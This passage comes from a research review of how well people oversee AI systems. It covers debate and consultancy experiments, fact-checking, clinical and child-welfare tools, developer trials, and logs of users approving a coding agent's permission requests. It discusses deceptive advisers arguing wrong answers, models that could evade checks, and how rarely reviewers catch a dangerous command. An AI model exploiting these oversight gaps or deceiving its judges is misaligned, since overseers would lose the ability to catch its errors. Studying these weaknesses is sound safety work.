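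0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.755

The participants scored 75.4 per cent, so the simple strategy would explain the whole gain if the model does no better on questions people know than on the others. If it does better on the questions people know, copying explains less of the gain.

For the story questions, the same calculation gives 72 per cent, below the participants' 77 per cent. Recchia and colleagues also found no link between the number of messages and accuracy on these questions. According to Bowman and colleagues, participants asked the model for quotations and then searched the story for them, which is a way of checking its answers. The story data are therefore better evidence of oversight than the exam data, although they come from only four people.

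### How the baseline can decide the result

Whether a method seems to work depends on what it is compared with. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consulting a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Dishonest human advisers deceived judges in 40 per cent of their consultancies. Judges' overall accuracy in consultancies was 74 per cent, so they must have been right about 88 per cent of the time when the adviser was honest. The next table uses the rates for honest and dishonest advisers to estimate how accurate judges would be if the adviser were right more often.

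| How often the adviser is right | Judge with one adviser | Copying the adviser | Judge of a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 50% | 84% |
| 75% | 81% | 75% | 84% |
| 90% | 85% | 90% | 84% |

Debate leads by 10 points when the adviser is right half the time and by 3 when it is right three-quarters of the time. When the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, judges do best by copying it. The calculation assumes that judges behave the same way however often the adviser is right. People who knew that their adviser was usually right would probably defer to it more, and a debate judge who knew which side the model favoured might also defer more.

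An adviser that is wrong half the time is useful in experiments because it stands in for a model that has learned to sound right to people who cannot tell the difference, and because it produces enough wrong advice to study. But if judges do better with debate than with this adviser, that shows only that debate improves on a source that is no more accurate than chance. An organisation with a mostly accurate model needs to compare debate with open consultancy. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published test in which human judges had done better with any oversight method than with open consultancy from a modern model.

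Different baselines also help explain why the early debate studies disagree. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments with a baseline of quotations alone, which had already raised accuracy. Michael and colleagues had no group that saw only quotations, so part of their judges' 84 per cent accuracy may be due to the quotations rather than the exchange of arguments.

### Human judges since late 2025

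The clearest gain over an AI more accurate than the human raters comes from a study of fact-checking. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7 per cent of them correctly. The 475 human raters judged 75.1 per cent correctly on average, and their majority vote was correct for 80.6 per cent.

The AI was unsure about 280 of the sentences. It was right on only 60.5 per cent of these, while the majority vote was right on 71.3 per cent. Letting people decide these cases and the AI the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. That figure is probably a little too high, because the team used the same sentences to pick one of the best-performing cut-offs for "unsure".

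The researchers then tried ten ways of helping the raters with the unsure cases, each with a different group. Showing the AI's verdict, reasoning or confidence made raters rely on it too much. Showing only its search results and selected evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this help, overall accuracy reached 91.3 per cent, which implies people were right on about 85 per cent of the 280 sentences.

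As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and help that pushed them towards an answer made their ratings worse.

Newer debate studies use many more judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people and gave each person one topic to judge. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known technologies such as "mirror life". Judges chose between two statements before and after reading the debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028), whereas accuracy with a single adviser changed from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

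This result is weaker than it looks. The percentages imply that 92 people were in the debate condition and 53 of them gave the right final answer. The 95 per cent interval for their final accuracy runs from about 47 to 67 per cent, which includes the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The debate group also started 10 points below the single-adviser group, so it had more room to improve. Its final accuracy was 9 points higher than the single-adviser group's, but that difference could be due to chance (p of about 0.24).

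Carro and colleagues based their minimum sample of 200 on a conventional medium effect, with 20 people for each combination of method and prior belief. Detecting a true difference between 49 and 58 per cent would take nearly 500 people in each of the two conditions. The study still gives some reason to combine judges, because accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when the researchers grouped people's answers and weighted each vote by the person's confidence.

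Carro and colleagues built on *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), which tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19 with judges who held opposing beliefs. The gains for human judges were smaller in the earlier study, though those judges started with higher accuracy.

Two other findings bear on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In a preregistered study of 369 judges, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*) found that changing how one side argued moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side, whether or not it was right. In Jones and colleagues' study, chatbots had an advantage when arguing for the truth only if people were already very confident of their answers, though no rival debater was present to expose the falsehoods.

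### Few judges or few questions

The studies differ greatly in how they divide their effort between people and questions.

| Study | Judges | Answers per judge | Questions | Adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | 4 per task | 200 | 100 per condition | Unpublished Anthropic model |
| Michael and colleagues | 19 | 413 sessions in all | Several per story | People and GPT-4 |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | 192 | 4 | 192 | GPT-3.5 |
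| Recchia and colleagues, second study | 106 | 48 | 48 | GPT-4 |
| Jain and colleagues, unaided raters | 475 | Up to 28 | 1,918 | None |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 | 1 | 100, on 10 topics | Claude Opus 4.5 |

A small group of judges makes sense when the work needs training or skill. Michael and colleagues' two best judges got all 36 of their debates right. A study that hires such people can show what a careful overseer could achieve, but it provides much less evidence about the reviewers an organisation would recruit.

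Studies of real work have the same problem. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers decided whether court files met a list of requirements, with or without an AI assistant. Each reviewer judged 12 cases and each condition produced 204 evaluations, so each condition had about 17 reviewers. If 5 per cent of the variation came from stable differences between reviewers, those 204 evaluations would provide about as much information as 130 independent ones.

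Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by taking one topic from each person, but their 100 questions come from only ten topics, and adding more judges would not make up for the small number of topics. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, and no outside expert checked them.

Studies with large samples of both people and questions are expensive. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, 106 people spent about 20 minutes on each of 48 questions, roughly 1,700 hours in total. The basic pay alone came to about $90,000. Few teams can afford to repeat such a study, so a repetition would probably have to use fewer people or easier questions.

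### Models that nobody can test again

Many of these experiments cannot be repeated exactly. OpenAI has withdrawn the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used in Recchia and colleagues' first study and in Michael and colleagues' experiment, and Bowman and colleagues' model was never public. If a new team used a current model and got a different result, it could not tell whether the original finding was a fluke or the change of model caused the difference.

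Experiments with fixed texts avoid this problem because new judges could read the same words ten years later. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' second study read answers that GPT-4 had written in advance, and Carro and colleagues' judges read finished debates. Parrish and colleagues used arguments by human writers, so their single-turn study does not depend on a model at all, and its dataset is public. Researchers who want free conversation can save every transcript and show it to new judges, although those judges could not ask their own questions.

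Repeating an experiment exactly would not show whether its result holds for current models. Some results from older models almost certainly no longer hold. In 2023, GPT-4 was so bad at defending wrong answers that judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87 per cent) than for the right one (74 per cent). Later, in Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, which used feedback after each conversation, participants followed a chatbot's advice 83 per cent of the time and another person's 65 per cent of the time.

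The methods people used to catch errors may also stop working. Most of the 40 genuine successes in Recchia and colleagues' first study involved getting GPT-3.5 to contradict itself. People would have fewer chances to do this with a more consistent model, and might have none with a deliberately deceptive model.

People's own knowledge will add less as well. If someone knows a share k of the answers and copies a model that is right on a share m of all questions, regardless of what the person knows, the gain over the model alone is

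gain = k × (1 − m)

If k is 43 per cent, the gain is 18 percentage points for a model that is right 57 per cent of the time and 4 points for one that is right 90 per cent of the time.

Debate might hold up better as models become stronger, because the opposing debater becomes stronger too. Michael and colleagues found some evidence for this when they compared GPT-4 with skilled human debaters. With the humans, accuracy was higher in debates and lower in consultancies, but neither difference was statistically significant on its own, and people differ from GPT-4 in more than skill. Experiments in which AI models oversee other models are less encouraging. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a 2025 study of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method worked less well as the overseen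 model became stronger.

Findings about people are more likely to last than findings about a model's weaknesses. The freelancers who became surer of wrong answers after 20 minutes of research did so because of how they searched for and weighed evidence, and a new model will not change that. A better-informed model could make the problem worse, because its wrong answers will contain more true statements for people to verify.

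## Evidence from workplaces and deployed systems

Most participants in the experiments described so far lost little by being wrong. Results vary more where decisions have consequences. Child-welfare staff often went against faulty risk scores, and a large trial of AI-supported breast screening found no increase in missed cancers, but users of a coding agent approved 97 per cent of its permission requests. Researchers in workplaces, however, can seldom choose who works with the AI and often cannot tell which decisions were right.

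### Faulty risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

Workers at the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a statistical tool that draws on administrative records. It displays a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will remove a child from home or that someone will report the family again. If the removal score was 18 or more, staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation. A fault in the database queries made the tool read some past events as zero, so it sometimes displayed the wrong score.

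De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen. The data covered 11,802 referrals from 2015 to 2017 and left out cases that the law required staff to investigate.

Staff used the tool but did not follow it blindly. Among cases whose correct score called for an investigation, the share they investigated rose from 58 per cent before the tool was introduced to 71 per cent afterwards, while the share of all cases investigated stayed at about 45 per cent. Staff investigated 66 per cent of all cases the tool flagged, but 57 per cent of those it flagged by mistake. They were even less likely to be misled by scores that were too low. Among cases that displayed a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose risk the tool had understated and about 30 per cent of the rest.

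The fault did not affect cases at random, which limits what these gaps can show. A case with an understated score was riskier than other cases with the same score, and staff could read the missing records themselves. Even a worker who never looked at the score would have investigated such cases more often. The gap between 60 and 30 per cent therefore shows that staff used other information, but not that they noticed an error.

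A better test compares cases that should have had similar scores but displayed different ones. Among cases that should have carried a flag, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, which is the study's best evidence that low scores did not make them less vigilant. The rise from 58 to 71 per cent, however, suggests that scores did influence decisions. Perhaps the cases with understated scores also involved more alarming calls.

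The evidence on mistaken flags is weaker. Staff investigated 57 per cent of these cases, and some of those investigations may reflect over-reliance. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not recreate the fault for cases from before the tool was introduced, so nobody knows how many of these families staff would have investigated anyway. A "correct" score is also only what the tool would have displayed without the fault, and it can itself be wrong because the tool makes ordinary prediction errors.

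The researchers suggest that staff coped well because they could consult the call and the original records, and because they had learned the job without a score. If so, workers who joined after 2016 might do worse.

### AI in breast screening

Random assignment removes many of these doubts. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening or to screening with AI. In the ordinary group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University, the AI used a risk score to send each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

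The main outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) was the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 women against 93 (HealthDay, 2026). The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was worse by more than a preset margin, and it was not.

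ecancer reports that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years, which is more than the data can support. With 82 cancers against 93, a rough 95 per cent interval runs from about a third fewer to nearly a fifth more. A trial of more than 100,000 women thus produced only about 175 of the events that matter most.

The evidence for benefits during screening is stronger. Ordinary screening detected 73.8 per cent of cancers, and AI-supported screening detected significantly more (p = 0.031). Epocrates reports that specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups. *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) summarises earlier analyses of the trial, which found 44 per cent less reading work and 29 per cent more cancers detected with AI support.

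These results are compatible with the laboratory experiment in which a tool's misses led radiologists to overlook cancers too. The experiment measured the harm from the tool's misses, while the trial measured the tool's net effect. Suppose a tool misses 10 of every 100 cancers. If radiologists' detection of those 10 falls from 71 to 39 per cent, as in the experiment, they miss about three more cancers. A gain of four percentage points among the other 90 more than makes up for that.

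MASAI compared two complete procedures that differed in the number of readers as well as in whether readers saw the AI's marks, so it cannot show how much its radiologists over-relied on the AI. Its results support the particular division of work it tested, but they do not prove that radiologists catch an AI's mistakes.

### Detection after the AI is switched off

Field studies can also follow people for months, long enough to test whether working with AI weakens their own skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help them find polyps. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in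 the three months after.

The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The comparison depends on nothing else having changed. All four centres introduced the AI within three weeks of one another, so any other change that winter would look like an effect of the AI. One such change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme and the centres filled the free places from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. More than a third of the patients in the main comparison had no recorded reason for their colonoscopy.

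The doctors' results with AI make a change in patients or workload more plausible. In the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies with AI, compared with 28.4 per cent without it a few months earlier. Lost skill could explain this decline only if the loss was greater than the AI's help. Different patients or busier days could explain both this decline and the one in unaided colonoscopies. After adjustment, however, the decline with AI could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues favour lost skill as the explanation. They add that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI if the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it.

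*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of lost skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, then looked for the same effect in Norway and found none. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3 per cent of patients before the AI period and 27.2 per cent after it.

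| Experienced doctors working without AI | Odds of a detection, after AI against before | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 doctors | 0.69 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Norway, 6 doctors | 0.93 | 0.76 to 1.12 |

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A rough test of the difference between their odds ratios gives a p-value of 0.07, and the Norwegian interval still includes a fall from 28 to 23 per cent. Neither study had a group of doctors who never used the AI, though the Norwegian one was planned in advance. It is still unclear whether using the AI makes doctors worse at detection without it. To find out, researchers would need many centres that start using AI at different, randomly chosen times, not just more colonoscopies from the same few doctors.

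AI may also bring smaller benefits in routine use than in trials. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. In *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, which covers about 17,600 colonoscopies, the rate was 29.5 per cent with AI and 27.3 per cent without. That study did not assign AI at random, so part of the gap between the 8-point and 2-point differences may come from which patients and doctors had it.

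### Developers who thought they were faster

People can also misjudge how much an AI helps them in their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks on software projects where they had worked for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI.

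Tasks took the developers 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, with a 95 per cent interval of 2 to 39 per cent. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

A trial with few people and many tasks can measure the effect on those people quite well, especially when everyone works both with and without AI, as the developers did here. The developers also forecast how long each task would take before it was randomly assigned, which let the researchers adjust for difficulty. The adjustment mattered because the AI group had slightly harder tasks by chance, and the unadjusted slowdown was 34 per cent.

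For a claim about developers in general, the sample is 16 people. If the effect of AI varies between developers with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a sample of 16 has a margin of error of about 10 points, however many tasks each developer completes. Adding this to the uncertainty in the trial would widen the interval to roughly −1 to 43 per cent, so the slowdown might not hold for similar developers elsewhere. This sampling error is much too small to explain the gap of about 40 points between belief and measurement.

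These developers checked the AI's work, accepting fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions and spending about 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. People can evidently reject much of an AI's output and still overestimate how much it helps.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
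|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates suggest that AI had started to save time, but METR considers them unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned by coin flip to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

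If developers withhold tasks from a trial, it can miss most of AI's benefit. Suppose AI saves 5 per cent of the time on 70 of a developer's 100 equally long tasks and 50 per cent on the other 30. The true average saving is 18.5 per cent. If the developer submits only the first 70, even a perfectly randomised trial will report 5 per cent, because randomisation prevents bias only in the comparison between submitted tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, tried to account for the missing developers and tasks. Using assumptions that deliberately favoured large benefits, it estimated a speedup of about 20 per cent.

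Surveys avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI, but bring back the problem of people misjudging its effect on their work. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had changed their work, and the median answer was that it made them three times as fast. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. AI tools have improved since these studies, so none of the figures is a guide to how much AI speeds up work now. Finding people willing to work without AI will probably get harder.

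### What logs show about supervising agents

Coding agents run commands and change files on their own, and their providers can record how people supervise them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asked permission for each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 to 9 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent).

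Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching and intervening. That may be right, but interruptions are a poor measure of errors caught. Users most often interrupted to add missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). If experienced users also set longer tasks, they have more opportunities to interrupt in each turn.

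Some of the trend may come from who keeps using the product. People who dislike letting an agent work alone may quit the product before their 750th session, which would raise the share of unsupervised sessions even if nobody changed their habits.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives newer figures. Users approved 97 per cent of permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented before starting work. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off.

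Researchers cannot tell from a high approval rate, such as 97 per cent, whether reviewers were careless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of requests, while a reviewer who refused 3 per cent at random would approve 97 per cent and stop only 3 per cent of the dangerous ones. To tell good reviewers from bad ones, researchers need to know which requests should have been refused, and logs do not contain that information.

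Anthropic ran a test with a known correct response. It had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and partway through each session one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

With a sample this large, the average is precise to about two percentage points. But the testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not destroy anything of theirs, and people may be more careful with their own files. The decline over time is less certain than the average because, unless the company randomised when the dangerous command appeared, testers who clicked through many requests quickly may have been less careful from the start.

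Approval logs also omit much of the supervision that happens elsewhere. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites interviews that identified four forms of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) likewise found that oversight begins when developers configure the agent. A developer who restricts an agent to a copy of the project can sensibly approve everything it does there, but the approval log will look the same as a reckless user's.

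Some reviewing no longer involves a person. The developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) delegated a larger share of reviewing to other agents than of any other supervisory work, though they often kept a final check for themselves. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), however, only 20 per cent of developers kept or audited records of what their agents had done.

### How the field compares with the laboratory

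Field and laboratory evidence both indicate that people need independent information to catch an AI's errors. The hotline staff had the call and the original records, and some laboratory participants could compare an AI's figure with the source table. Both also suggest that people's reports are a poor guide to what the AI does for them. The developers in METR's study misjudged their speed, and trust questionnaires only weakly predict reliance.

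Laboratory participants who checked emissions tables caught at least 31 per cent of every type of planted error, while Anthropic's testers, who met a single dangerous command among many harmless ones, caught it in 13.6 per cent of cases. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the gap is consistent with frequent errors making laboratory participants unusually watchful. At the hotline, however, trained staff resisted many wrong scores in decisions about real families. Differences in training, stakes and access to information could all explain this, and no study has varied them in a workplace.

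Field studies can have small samples of people even when they record many observations. The thousands of colonoscopies came from 19 doctors in Poland and 13 in Norway. Even when the number of people is large, a precise estimate can be misleading. With a million logged decisions, an approval rate of 97 per cent would be accurate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, but it would not show how many of the approvals were mistakes.

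Vendors also have a conflict of interest when they publish data on their own products. Anthropic published its approval figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check it had built. The figures may still be accurate, and the test with planted commands is more informative than anything outsiders have been able to run on the product. But the company decided what to measure and publish, and independent researchers cannot reanalyse the sessions. They could repeat the planted-command test with their own participants, preferably on projects the participants care about.
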